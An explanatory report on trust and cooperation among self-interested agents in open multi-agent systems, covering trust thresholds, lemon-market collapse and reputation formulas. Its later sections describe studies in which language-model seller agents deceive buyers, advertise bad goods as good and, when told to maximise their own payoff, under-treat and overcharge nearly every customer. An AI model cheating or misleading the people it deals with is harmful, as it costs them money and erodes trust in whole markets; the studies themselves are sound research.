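# Cooperation with untrustworthy agents in open multi-agent systems

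## What is an open system of agents, and what does it mean to trust a partner in one?

A multi-agent system is a collection of computer programs, called agents, that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. The system is open when the agents belong to different owners, can enter and leave at will, and are not guaranteed to behave in any particular way. Agents in an open system can gain a lot by cooperating, since one may have data or skills that another lacks, but each agent runs the risk that its partner will not do its part. Computational trust is the field of computer science that studies how an agent can decide which partners to depend on. It emerged in the 1990s, drawing on sociology, psychology and game theory, and now applies to AI systems that buy, sell and negotiate for people and companies.

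### Agents with different owners

Computer scientists have never agreed on a definition of an agent. A common definition, from Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents*, is a computer system that is situated in some environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. An autonomous system acts without intervention from people or other systems and controls its own behaviour. This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat.

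An agent's control over its own behaviour matters most for cooperation. An ordinary software component runs a public procedure whenever another program calls it, but an agent can refuse a request, or accept it and then do something else. Wooldridge points out that getting help from an agent takes negotiation or payment, because nobody can assume that it shares their goals.

In a closed team that difficulty hardly arises, because one designer builds all the agents, or at least decides what they are all for. In a warehouse where one company runs all the robots, a robot's signal that an aisle is clear may be wrong because a sensor failed, but no robot has anything to gain from sending a false signal. Early research on distributed artificial intelligence took this setting for granted. Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), was among the first attempts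 to put trust into a form a program could use. It quotes the computer scientist Rosenschein, who wrote in 1985 that it was "absolutely essential" to know that the agents were trustworthy. Marsh thought this assumption workable in a laboratory but unreasonable anywhere else.

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004) explain in *FIRE* that when agents can enter a system freely and have different owners, they are likely to be unreliable and self-interested, none can know everything about its surroundings, and no central authority can control them all.

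Cryptography can prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but the sender of a properly signed message can still offer worthless goods. A central institution can watch for forbidden actions and punish them, but it has more trouble judging quality, because whether a deal went well depends partly on what the buyer wanted. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, therefore add a social kind of control, in which agents keep track of how their partners behave, tell each other, and stop dealing with the bad ones. Trust and reputation are part of this social control, which complements cryptography and institutions.

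*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004), a survey of the field, includes electronic business and peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers serve each other directly, among its examples of open systems. Many newer participants in open systems are language-model agents. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, so given a written goal and a description of the situation, it can write a plausible next step. A language-model agent combines such a model with a program that carries out the step, for instance by sending a message or making a payment, feeds the result back to the model as text, and repeats until the task is done.

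In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect these agents to form their own economic layer, aided by shared technical standards such as Agent2Agent, which lets agents built by different companies exchange messages. In one of their scenarios, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation, and one pays the other to give way. The first relies on the second to withdraw, and the second relies on the first to pay. Neither can know from a common message format or an identity check whether the other will follow through. Tomašev and colleagues also expect such systems to make decisions too fast for people to supervise in real time, so the owners can't always step in and the agent itself needs some way to judge its partner.

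### Four dispositions and one missing report

Suppose a buyer agent needs a market report worth 10 to its owner. A seller agent that the buyer has never dealt with offers one for 6, payable in advance. An honest seller spends 5 making the report and delivers it. A cheat is an agent that defects, meaning it takes the benefit of an agreement without delivering its side. In this case, it keeps the 6 and sends nothing.

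| What happens | Buyer | Seller | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | +4 | +1 | +5 |
| Buyer pays, seller defects | −6 | +6 | 0 |

The honest sale creates 5 units of value. Cheating creates none; it only moves 6 from the buyer to the cheat.

The buyer's outcome depends partly on the seller's disposition, meaning how it tends to treat others. An honest agent keeps agreements even when it would gain by breaking them. An opportunistic agent keeps them only while that benefits it more than breaking them, so it may serve a regular customer faultlessly and cheat a one-time buyer. A malicious agent sets out to do damage and may accept losses to do so. An incompetent agent tries to deliver but fails, through bad data or faulty code. Agents built on language models can also fail by hallucinating, or fluently producing false statements, which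 Tomašev and colleagues list among the known flaws of current agents. An agent doesn't need an inner life to have any of these dispositions, which can come from its owner's instructions, its training, or a bug.

Now the buyer pays and no report arrives. A seller with any of the four dispositions could be responsible, including an honest one, because even a well-built agent has only partial control over its environment and its actions sometimes fail. Some invented figures illustrate how little the buyer has learned about the cause. Suppose that 80 per cent of sellers are honest, 10 per cent incompetent, 5 per cent opportunistic and 5 per cent malicious. Suppose also that honest sellers fail a new customer 5 per cent of the time, incompetent ones 50 per cent, opportunists 90 per cent, and malicious ones always. Out of 1,000 first purchases, 185 then go wrong: 40 with honest sellers, 50 with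 incompetent ones, 45 with opportunists and 50 with malicious ones. The failure lowers the chance that this seller is honest from 80 per cent to about 22, but it leaves the four explanations almost equally likely.

The same overlap appears in simulated markets. Huynh and colleagues simulated one with 100 service providers, of which 10 were good, 55 ordinary, 10 bad and 25 intermittent, and scored the value of each service to the customer from −10 to 10. An ordinary provider's average score was between 0 and 5 and a bad provider's between −10 and 0, with individual scores for both types varying around the average with a standard deviation of 2. Intermittent providers' scores varied at random between −5 and 5. A score of −1 could therefore come from an ordinary, bad or intermittent provider.

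These categories describe what a provider produces, not its motives. They are enough for choosing a provider but less useful for deciding how to deal with a bad one. Withholding payment until delivery would get many opportunists to deliver, but it wouldn't help an agent that cannot write the report.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

People often confuse trust, trustworthiness and reputation in everyday speech. Trust is an agent's willingness to depend on a partner, given its estimate of how that partner will act. Trustworthiness is how the partner behaves when an agent does depend on it. Reputation is what others have publicly recorded or said about the partner's past conduct. On eBay, an example Pinyol and Sabater-Mir use, customers give a seller positive, neutral or negative points, and the site displays the total with coloured stars.

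Trustworthiness, reputation, and trust do not always go together. An honest seller that opened for business this morning is trustworthy but has no reputation, and may find that nobody trusts it. A seller with hundreds of good ratings is no longer trustworthy once its owner decides to take the next round of payments and disappear, even though its reputation is still excellent and buyers still trust it.

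Marsh represented trust as a number from −1 up to, but not including, +1. Zero means neither trust nor distrust, as with a stranger, and −1 means complete distrust, which normally takes some bad history to justify. Marsh excluded +1 because it would mean blind trust, which involves no weighing of evidence and so, in Marsh's view, is not trust. This report uses "naive trust" to mean cooperating with every partner without using evidence about any of them, although Marsh would not have called that trust.

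Trust also varies with the task. Marsh's example is a brother whom one would trust to drive to the airport but not to fly the plane. The thesis therefore computes a separate value for each situation:

T(y, α) = U(α) × I(α) × T̂(y)

Here y is the partner and α is the situation. U(α), from −1 to +1, is the utility the deciding agent expects from the situation; I(α), from 0 to 1, is how important the situation is to that agent; and T̂(y) is its general estimate of the partner from past dealings. With a utility of 0.8, an importance of 0.5 and a general estimate of 0.5, trust in this situation is 0.2, and the agent cooperates if that exceeds a threshold, which depends partly on the risk. Two agents with identical histories can still reach different answers, because in Marsh's scheme an optimist takes its general estimate from the best of its past values, a pessimist from the worst, and a realist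 from the average.

The arithmetic has faults, several of which Marsh flagged. If the situation is harmful and the agent distrusts the partner, the two negative values multiply to a positive one, so an agent following the formula would trust the partner. Marsh also wanted the values to represent the probability of trustworthy behaviour, which cannot be negative. Folding the stakes into the trust value also makes a low result ambiguous, since it may mean that the partner is doubtful or only that the deal is small. Huynh and colleagues avoid this by defining trust as an agent's subjective probability, assessed in advance, that the partner will perform a particular action that affects the agent's own action.

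Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that trust involves more than a probability. On their account, a buyer decides to depend on a seller because of a set of beliefs. It believes that the seller is able to produce the report, intends to do so, will not change its mind, and is confident of its own ability. It also believes that it needs this seller, or at least does better with it than without, and that the report will be produced. The degree of trust is the product of the strengths of the buyer's beliefs that the seller has the opportunity to act, is able to act, and will act.

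Estimating a seller's ability, willingness and opportunity separately helps a buyer choose a safeguard. For example, two buyers may both be sure that the seller has the opportunity to do the job. One puts its ability at 0.9 and its willingness at 0.6, while the other puts ability at 0.6 and willingness at 0.9. Both multiply their estimates and get the same overall trust, 0.54. The first buyer doubts the seller's willingness, so it should look for a guarantee or pay on delivery. The second doubts the seller's ability, so it should ask for a sample or give the seller an easier job.

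Castelfranchi and Falcone were answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that the word "trust" adds nothing to the analysis of commerce beyond a calculation of risk. They grant that Williamson would be right if trust were only a probability. The probability seems to be enough for deciding whether to pay 6 now, at least for a buyer that goes by expected value. The beliefs behind the probability matter for related decisions, such as which evidence to collect beforehand and which safeguard to ask for.

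An agent that trusts too much hands work to bad partners and neglects to check the results. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe how an agent that trusts too little passes over good partners, waits for more proof than it needs, and spends time and money on controls that get in the way. They say an agent should stop gathering evidence when the next piece costs more than it is worth. Calibrated reliance means relying on, checking or avoiding a partner to the degree that minimises expected cost, given the available evidence.

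### Why a one-off deal invites defection

A seller may keep the money without delivering even if it isn't malicious. The trust game, a standard model in game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), describes the sale of the report. The buyer moves first and either abstains or pays. If it pays, the seller either delivers or defects. The seller gets 1 if it delivers and 6 if it defects, so a seller that considers only its own payoff defects. A buyer that foresees this abstains, because it would get −6 by paying and 0 by abstaining. Both end up with nothing, although payment and delivery would have left the buyer with 4 and the seller with 1.

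The Prisoner's Dilemma exposes both agents to the risk that only the first mover faces in the trust game. It is named after a story in which police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. In a version closer to trade, two agents agree to swap reports. Making a report lowers an agent's payoff by 5, and receiving one raises it by 10. They send at the same time, so neither can wait to see what the other does. Each cell below lists the agent's own payoff first, then its partner's.

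| | Partner delivers | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent delivers** | 5, 5 | −5, 10 |
| **Agent withholds** | 10, −5 | 0, 0 |

If the partner delivers, withholding earns 10 instead of 5. If the partner withholds, withholding earns 0 instead of −5. Withholding is better by 5 in either case, so the agent does not need to guess what its partner will do. The partner reasons the same way, so both withhold and get 0, when they could have each earned 5 by delivering.

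Both results depend on the deal being a one-off. Ramchurn and colleagues note that an agent that has lost out through poor goods, late delivery or short payment will usually avoid the partner responsible. A seller that might see the buyer again therefore risks losing the earnings from later orders if it steals. In a one-off deal with no witnesses, it has no such earnings to lose. Open systems make one-off deals easy to arrange, since a seller can leave as soon as it has the money.

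Some theorists build this conflict of interest into the definition of trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone quote one such definition, which says that a person trusts someone only if her reliance gives him a selfish reason to let her down. They criticize this as a "Prisoner's Dilemma syndrome". They reply that agents with a common goal also depend on each other, and that being relied on can give a partner a motive to perform, for example to show what it can do. They seem right about the concept, because a buyer still has to trust a well-meaning seller not to bungle the job, and a payoff table for delivering and defecting leaves out that risk. But when strangers trade for money, the trusted partner usually has a selfish reason to let the other down as well.

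The buyer that abstains in the trust game also assumes that every seller considers only its own payoff. In an actual market, some sellers deliver regardless of their payoff, perhaps because their owners built them to. The buyer gives up a gain of 4 each time it turns one of these sellers away. Its choice therefore depends on whether the probability of facing one is above the trust threshold, the probability of honest conduct at which the buyer begins to gain on average from dealing with a stranger.

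## When does trusting a stranger pay, and how do a few cheats cost everyone?

In the sale of the market report, the buyer gains 4 if the seller delivers and loses 6 if it defects. A buyer that cannot tell honest sellers from cheats is gambling when it pays a stranger. Write b for the gain, c for the loss and p for the probability that the seller delivers. The buyer's average result per deal is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

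which is positive only if p is greater than c / (b + c). This fraction is the trust threshold. In the example it is 6 / (4 + 6), or 0.6, so a buyer that goes by expected value should pay a stranger only if more than six sellers in ten deliver.

The sociologist James Coleman's 1982 essay *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* reached the same rule by comparing trust to a bet. A person should trust if the odds of a good outcome, p / (1 − p), are greater than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. In one of Coleman's examples, a manager at the merchant bank Hambros committed £200,000 within minutes because a Norwegian shipowner telephoned to ask for it. The manager knew how much the bank could lose, but the gain was future business, which was harder to estimate. If the bank had expected to make £2,000 from it (an invented figure), the shipowner would have had to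 be more than 99 per cent likely to repay. Because the threshold depends on the ratio of loss to gain, a small purchase can require more trust than a large one.

### How a fifth of the sellers takes half the benefit

Suppose for simplicity that honest sellers always deliver and all other sellers are cheats who never do. The buyer gains 4 from a deal with an honest seller and loses 6 to a cheat. If every seller is honest, a buyer with naive trust, who pays everyone, earns 4 per deal. If 20 per cent are cheats, that buyer earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.0 per deal, which is half as much.

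Cheats do disproportionate damage because a buyer who meets one loses the 6 it paid and also misses the 4 it would have gained from an honest seller. Each percentage point of cheats therefore lowers the buyer's average gain per deal by 0.1. Even when 60 per cent of sellers are honest, the buyer gains nothing on average.

The buyer can do better by checking a seller before paying, such as by asking for a sample. With a free check that made no mistakes, it would pay only honest sellers and earn p × 4 for each seller it met. The table compares this with the buyer's best choice without a check, which is to pay every seller when p is above the threshold and none when it is below.

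| Honest sellers | Naive trust | Best choice without a check | With a perfect check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 50% | −1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | −4.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Above the threshold, the buyer would have paid without the check, so the check is worth the expected losses it prevents, (1 − p) × 6. Below the threshold, the buyer would have walked away, so the check is worth the expected gains it recovers, p × 4. The check is worth most at the threshold, where the buyer is least sure whether to pay. Coleman observed that people look for information to move their estimate away from this point.

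Most checks cost something, and doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to test a patient before treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a 2013 article about fever in rural Burkina Faso, explains that a costly test makes sense only if its result might change the treatment. The test splits the single threshold into two. Doctors should do nothing when the disease is unlikely enough, treat without testing when it is likely enough, and test in between. If a perfect check on a seller costs 0.6, the buyer should use it when between 15 and 90 per cent of sellers are honest. Below that range the buyer should not buy, and above it the buyer should pay without checking.

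Checks also make mistakes, which narrows the range in which they pay. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025) gives formulas for medical tests that sometimes miss a disease or find one that isn't there. Suppose a check on sellers passes 90 per cent of the honest ones but also 20 per cent of the cheats, and still costs 0.6. By these formulas, it pays only when between about 38 and 81 per cent of sellers are honest. At 80 per cent, it leaves the buyer just 0.04 better off per seller, compared with 0.6 for a perfect check at the same price.

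### Where the benefit goes

The most visible loss comes from direct exploitation. When 80 per cent of sellers are honest, a naive buyer loses an average of 1.2 per deal to cheats, who gain the same amount.

Withdrawal by buyers is worse in that respect because nobody gains from it. Suppose the share of honest sellers slips to 59 per cent, just below the threshold. Buyers would lose 10 units in total over 100 purchases, so they stop buying. This saves them 10 units, but the honest sellers lose their combined profit of 59. It also prevents 59 purchases that would each have produced a report, creating 295 units of value in total.

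Buyers also tend to blame the whole market for one bad seller. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, followed 935,326 people who had opened eBay accounts in 2011. They scored each seller by the share of all its sales that had drawn positive feedback. eBay did not display this figure, so buyers could not use it to choose a seller. Buying from a seller in the top quarter instead of the bottom quarter raised the chance that the buyer would purchase anything on eBay again within 180 days by about 4 percentage points. The effect was strongest among buyers who had made only a few purchases. The effect is modest, and a low score can reflect carelessness as well as fraud. But buyers seldom returned to the same seller anyway, so most of the lost purchases would have gone to sellers who had no part in the bad experience.

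Buyers that stay can protect themselves by checking sellers, but this uses up part of the benefit even when no cheat succeeds. If a perfect check costs 0.6 and 80 per cent of sellers are honest, a buyer that checks everyone earns 2.6 per seller on average, which is 1.4 less than it would earn in an honest market. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes Indian housewives who had to pick through rice from the local bazaar because sellers had added stones of the same colour and shape. Akerlof also pointed out that where quality varies a lot, people with business talent can earn so much by telling good merchandise from bad that they go into trading instead of production.

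### How honest sellers leave the market

Honest sellers may leave too, and Akerlof's paper is best known for explaining why. The price of the report has so far been fixed at 6, but suppose buyers and sellers can negotiate. A buyer that cannot tell sellers apart receives something worth 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so it will pay at most 10p. If 80 per cent of sellers are honest, the buyer will pay up to 8, well above an honest seller's cost of 5. At 55 per cent, the buyer would refuse a price of 6, but the two can still agree on a price between 5 and 5.5.

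When fewer than 50 per cent of sellers are honest, the most a buyer will pay is less than the report costs to make, so honest sellers stop selling. Cheats have no production costs and would sell at any price, but once buyers realise that only cheats are left, they won't pay anything. No trade takes place, even though each honest trade would have created a surplus of 5.

Akerlof made the argument with used cars. An owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer doesn't, so both kinds sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls. In the formal version, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. If the price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer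 is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same thing happens at any other price, because the average quality on offer is at most half the price, which makes it worth at most three-quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

The collapse can also happen in stages. Suppose a market has 40 cheats and 60 honest sellers, and making the report costs 6.5 for 20 of the honest sellers, 5.5 for another 20 and 4 for the rest. Buyers will pay up to 6, so the sellers with a cost of 6.5 leave. Only half the remaining sellers are then honest, so buyers will pay no more than 5, and the sellers with a cost of 5.5 leave. That leaves 20 honest sellers among 60, so buyers offer at most 3.33, and the last honest sellers, whose cost is 4, leave too. If all 60 honest sellers had had a cost of 5, the market would have stayed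 open.

Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money buyers lose to cheats. How much business it drives away depends on the margin between what a product costs the seller and what it is worth to the buyer. If Akerlof's buyers had valued cars at more than twice what the owners did, every car would have sold. A seller that can make the report for 2 can stay in business as long as at least 20 per cent of sellers are honest. Services that cost little to produce can therefore survive a much larger share of cheats than expensive ones, if the price can fall.

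### The cost of too much suspicion

An agent that refuses to deal with any stranger is safe from cheats, but it loses the benefit of trade. If 80 per cent of sellers are honest, it gives up 2.0 per deal, exactly as much as a buyer that trusts everyone loses because of cheats. Its refusal also deprives honest sellers of their profit.

In an all-or-nothing purchase, a wrong estimate of p harms the buyer only if it puts the buyer on the wrong side of the threshold. If 80 per cent of sellers are honest, a buyer that estimates 70 per cent still buys and still earns 2.0, while one that estimates 50 per cent doesn't buy and earns nothing.

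An agent can often choose how much to commit. *The Right Amount of Trust* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2009) models an investor that decides how much money to entrust to a partner. An honest partner returns a share of what the investment produces, and a cheat keeps everything. The investor invests more when it believes a larger share of partners are honest, and its average income is highest when that belief matches the true share.

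Suppose that an honest partner pays back four times the square root of the investment, a dishonest partner pays back nothing, and 80 per cent of partners are honest. An investor that knows this puts in 2.56 and gains 2.56 on average. An investor that believes all partners are honest puts in 4, and one that believes 60 per cent are honest puts in 1.44. Each gains 2.40 on average, so a small error in either direction reduces the gain only slightly here. An investor that believes only 20 per cent are honest puts in 0.16 and gains just 1.12.

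Butler and colleagues looked for this pattern in the European Social Survey, which asks people to rate how far others can be trusted from 0 to 10. In a sample of about 102,000 people, income peaked at a trust level of around 7. People who answered 0 earned 14 per cent less than those at the peak, and people who answered 10 earned 7.3 per cent less. Income may rise with trust up to the peak partly because a good income makes people more trusting. That explains less well why income falls at the highest trust levels, and Butler and colleagues also found that more trusting people were more likely to report that a bank, shop or tradesperson had cheated them. Software agents have different gains and losses from people, so the survey doesn't show whether trusting too little or too much is worse for a program, but it does make it hard to assume that suspicion is the safe default.

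### Repeat business, uncertain odds and refunds

The threshold of 0.6 depends heavily on each of three assumptions: there is only one deal, p is known, and there is no way to get the money back.

Repeat business lowers the threshold. Suppose the buyer needs five reports and can stay with a seller that delivers the first one. Finding an honest seller is then worth 20 instead of 4, while the buyer still loses only 6 to a cheat. The threshold falls to 6 / 26, or about 0.23. This lower threshold applies only if cheats fail to deliver on the first deal, but an opportunistic seller may deliver four small orders and then keep the money for a large fifth one.

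If the buyer doesn't know p, it can use its average estimate for a single purchase. Suppose it thinks the share of honest sellers is equally likely to be 50 or 90 per cent. The average is 70 per cent, so paying a stranger earns 1.0 on average. If it found out the true share first, it would trade only in the better case and earn 1.5 on average. Evidence about p, such as the buyer's own past dealings, is therefore useful even when the buyer knows nothing about a particular seller. The share of honest sellers may also depend on how buyers behave. Butler and colleagues mention that swindlers may seek out trusting people, and in an open system, having many naive buyers gives more cheats a reason to enter.

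If a refund lets the buyer recover half its payment from a cheat, the loss c falls from 6 to 3 and the threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. Akerlof noted that guarantees shift the risk of poor quality from the buyer to the seller, and that brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying the brand again. Such arrangements can also change how sellers behave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model sellers deceived buyers less when they could post a warrant, a stake that a seller forfeits if its claim turns out to be false.

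### Markets run by language models

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated a used-car market with 12 language-model buyers and 12 seller accounts. A single deceptive agent ran some of the accounts and advertised poor cars as better ones. Buyers made roughly 10 bids per round when it had 3 accounts and about 6 when it had 9. Even with 9 accounts, it took only 10 to 17 per cent of the revenue. Buyers mostly avoided the bad cars, but they also bought much less. Some of that fall must come from having only 3 honest sellers left to buy from. Karten and colleagues fixed the number of honest sellers, so their market could not show honest sellers leaving in the way Akerlof described.

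Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied a harder kind of purchase, in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as with car repairs. Each market had four sellers and four buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Every buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be small or big, and only the sellers could tell which. Solving the problem was worth 10. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. Sellers could under-treat a big problem, over-treat a small one, or give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. A buyer that stayed out of the market received 1.6.

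In this market, a buyer can gain by dealing with a known cheat. If the seller always provides the cheap treatment, the buyer's problem is solved half the time, so the buyer earns 5 minus the price on average. At a price of 3 the buyer earns 2, which is better than staying out. Economic theory predicts that competition between selfish sellers will push the price down to 3.

Erlei and Meub ran 600 one-off markets, 50 for each combination of three sets of rules and four seller goals. With no rules, sellers without a stated goal charged about 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. They always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price, and no buyer approached them. Buyers also stayed away from sellers instructed to care only about fairness, because these sellers had no way to prove their honesty. They charged about 4 and 8 and seldom planned to cheat, so buyers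 could have earned around 4 on average. Only sellers instructed to maximise the joint payoff attracted buyers, at prices so low that the sellers lost money. A liability rule, which forced sellers to solve the problem, brought every buyer into the market whatever the sellers' goal.

When the same agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers entered the market, but the cheating continued. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff under-treated every big problem, at an average price of about 4. A buyer could expect to earn 1 from such a deal and 1.6 from staying out, but most kept buying. Erlei and Meub conclude that buyers looked at the low price and ignored what the seller stood to gain by cheating.

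They also report that these buyers earned 160 in total when they could not recognise individual sellers and 55 when they could. Staying out would have earned them 102. Recognition does not explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of market also differed in how often buyers had small problems. Sellers under-treated every big problem, so buyers benefited only when their problem was small. Problems should have been small half the time, but the reported prices and incomes imply about 69 per cent in the markets without recognition and 47 per cent in those with it. At the intended rate, buyers would have earned about 79 without recognition and 67 with it, less than by staying out in either case.

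Erlei and Meub compared their results with those of an experiment on people that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011. The set-up was almost the same, except that human sellers also received 1.6 when they had no customers. The table covers repeated markets in which buyers could not recognise sellers. In the verifiable version, sellers had to charge for the treatment they had actually given.

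| | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rules** | | | |
| Buyers who bought | 73% | 77% | 67% |
| Big problems under-treated | 73% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Average price paid | 5.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| **Verifiable treatment** | | | |
| Buyers who bought | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Big problems under-treated | 53% | 100% | 97% |
| Average price paid | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

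Human sellers cheated often, but some treated their customers properly even when cheating would have earned them more, and more did so when the treatment was verifiable. GPT-5.1 sellers under-treated nearly everyone under both sets of rules, unless their instructions told them to consider the buyer. When told to be fair or to maximise the joint payoff, they under-treated at most 6 per cent of big problems in the market without rules. These results come from one model and short written goals, so other agents may behave differently. The honest sellers also faced a problem like the one Akerlof described, because on average those that aimed for fairness only broke even and those that maximised the joint payoff lost 0.8 per round. A business that had to cover its costs would have had little reason to keep running them.

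## What can an agent learn from its own dealings with a partner?

A buyer's own record of past deals with a seller is good evidence of how likely that seller is to deliver, because no third party can falsify it. But the record is usually short, and the seller may change its behaviour at any time. The buyer also gets no new evidence from its own dealings about sellers it has stopped using.

### Counting good and bad deals

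Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, describe a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. They designed it for a central site that pools everyone's ratings, but a single buyer can use it on its own deals. If a seller has delivered r times and failed s times, the estimated probability that it delivers next time is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula assumes that the seller has a fixed delivery rate, x, that the buyer doesn't know. At first, the buyer considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. It then multiplies the weight on each possible rate by x after a delivery, which favors high rates, and by 1 − x after a failure, which favors low ones. After r deliveries and s failures, the weight on each rate is proportional to xʳ(1 − x)ˢ. This is a beta distribution, and the formula above gives its average.

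A seller with 8 deliveries and 2 failures gets an estimate of 0.75, slightly below its success rate of 0.8, because the starting assumption counts as one extra delivery and one extra failure. These pull the estimate towards 0.5, but their effect shrinks as evidence accumulates, so 80 deliveries and 20 failures give 0.79. Jøsang and Ismail also let a buyer record a half-satisfactory deal as 0.5 of a success and 0.5 of a failure, and give expensive deals more weight than trivial ones.

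With no record, the formula gives 0.5. The trust threshold for the market report is 0.6, so a buyer that followed the formula would never place a first order, even if it knew that 80 per cent of strangers deliver. Choosing different starting counts fixes this. Starting with 4 successes and 1 failure gives strangers an estimate of 0.8, which falls to 0.67 after one failed deal. Starting with 1.6 and 0.4 also gives 0.8, but one failure lowers it to 0.53, and the buyer stops ordering. Small starting counts suit a market where most sellers deliver either nearly always or nearly never, because one failure there is strong evidence that the seller is of the second kind.

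### How much evidence is enough

With Jøsang and Ismail's formula, a single delivery raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.67, above the threshold. That justifies one more purchase, but the seller could easily be a bad long-term partner, because there is still a 36 per cent chance that its true delivery rate is below 0.6. After 8 deliveries and 2 failures, that chance is 12 per cent.

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) has the agent calculate its confidence as well as its estimate. Confidence is the share of the beta distribution that lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, it is 27 per cent after one delivery, 58 per cent after 8 deliveries and 2 failures, and about 99 per cent after 80 deliveries and 20 failures. An agent whose confidence is below a set minimum asks other agents about the partner. To reach a minimum of 95 per cent, a buyer would need around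 60 deals with a seller that delivers four times out of five, and few buyers deal with one seller that often.

An agent that uses a fixed margin can end up looking for evidence it doesn't need. After five failures and no deliveries, confidence is again 58 per cent, but the chance that the seller's true rate is above 0.6 is only 0.4 per cent, so more evidence would almost certainly leave the decision unchanged. After eight deliveries and two failures, confidence is the same, but there is much more doubt about whether the true rate is above 0.6.

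### When a reliable partner starts to cheat

TRAVOS assumes that a partner's behaviour doesn't change over time, which Teacy and colleagues admit is often unsafe. Suppose a buyer takes a chance on a new seller, which delivers 20 reports in a row and then keeps every later payment without delivering. The buyer gains 80 from the first 20 deals. It then estimates the probability of delivery at 21/22, or 0.95, and each betrayal lowers that estimate only a little. The buyer stops when the estimate falls to 0.6, after 13 betrayals. By then it has lost 78 of the 80.

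Jøsang and Ismail propose gradually forgetting old deals. After each deal, the buyer multiplies its counts of good and bad outcomes by a factor between 0 and 1, then adds the new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, a delivery from ten deals ago has only 0.35 times the weight of a new one. The buyer needs to store only the two current counts, not its full history.

With this factor, the 20 deliveries count as about 8.8, and the estimate before the first betrayal is 0.91. Five betrayals lower it to 0.82, 0.74, 0.67, 0.604 and 0.55, so the buyer stops after the fifth, having lost 30.

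Faster forgetting limits the loss further, but it also makes the buyer quicker to drop an honest seller that has bad luck. An honest seller might fail one time in five because its data sources are unreliable. The last column of the table shows how many failures in a row would make the buyer leave such a seller if its record so far matched that rate. If the buyer forgets nothing, the number depends on the length of the record, which is 100 deals here.

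| Forgetting factor | Estimate after 20 deliveries | Betrayals before the buyer stops | Left of the 80 gained | Failures in a row that end dealings with the honest seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.95 | 13 | 2 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 5 | 50 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 2 | 68 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 74 | 1 |

The honest seller is worth keeping, since the buyer gains an average of 2.0 per deal. But over 100 deals, the seller has a 47 per cent chance of failing three times in a row at some point, and with a forgetting factor of 0.9, that would usually make the buyer leave. A seller that delivers 95 per cent of the time is much safer, because the buyer would typically leave only after five failures in a row. Forgetting therefore most harms sellers whose true delivery rates are not far above the threshold.

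Forgetting old evidence also limits how high trust can rise, as Jøsang and Ismail point out. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the estimate can never exceed 0.92, however long the seller's record. A banker using this factor could never approve the Hambros loan, which required a probability above 99 per cent, while a banker who forgot nothing could approve it after 100 repayments without a default.

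*Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) reports a simulation of this kind of forgetting. The system it tests, BLADE, keeps separate counts for several properties of a seller, such as delivery time and the condition of the goods. Halfway through a series of ratings, the probability of one property rose from 0.7 to 0.9 and another's fell from 0.3 to 0.1. With forgetting, the error shrank much faster after the change, but the estimates were less stable before it. The best forgetting factor therefore depends on how often sellers change, which a buyer may not know.

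### Asking what kind of partner it is

Twenty deliveries followed by several failures in a row are unlikely from a seller with any fixed delivery rate. A buyer can react faster if it allows for the chance that the seller has changed. Suppose it assumes that a seller delivers 95 per cent of the time until it turns into a cheat, has a 1 per cent chance of turning before each deal, and never delivers again once it has turned. After the first failure, the chance that the seller has turned is 17 per cent, so the buyer orders again. After the second, it is 81 per cent, and the buyer stops, having lost 12.

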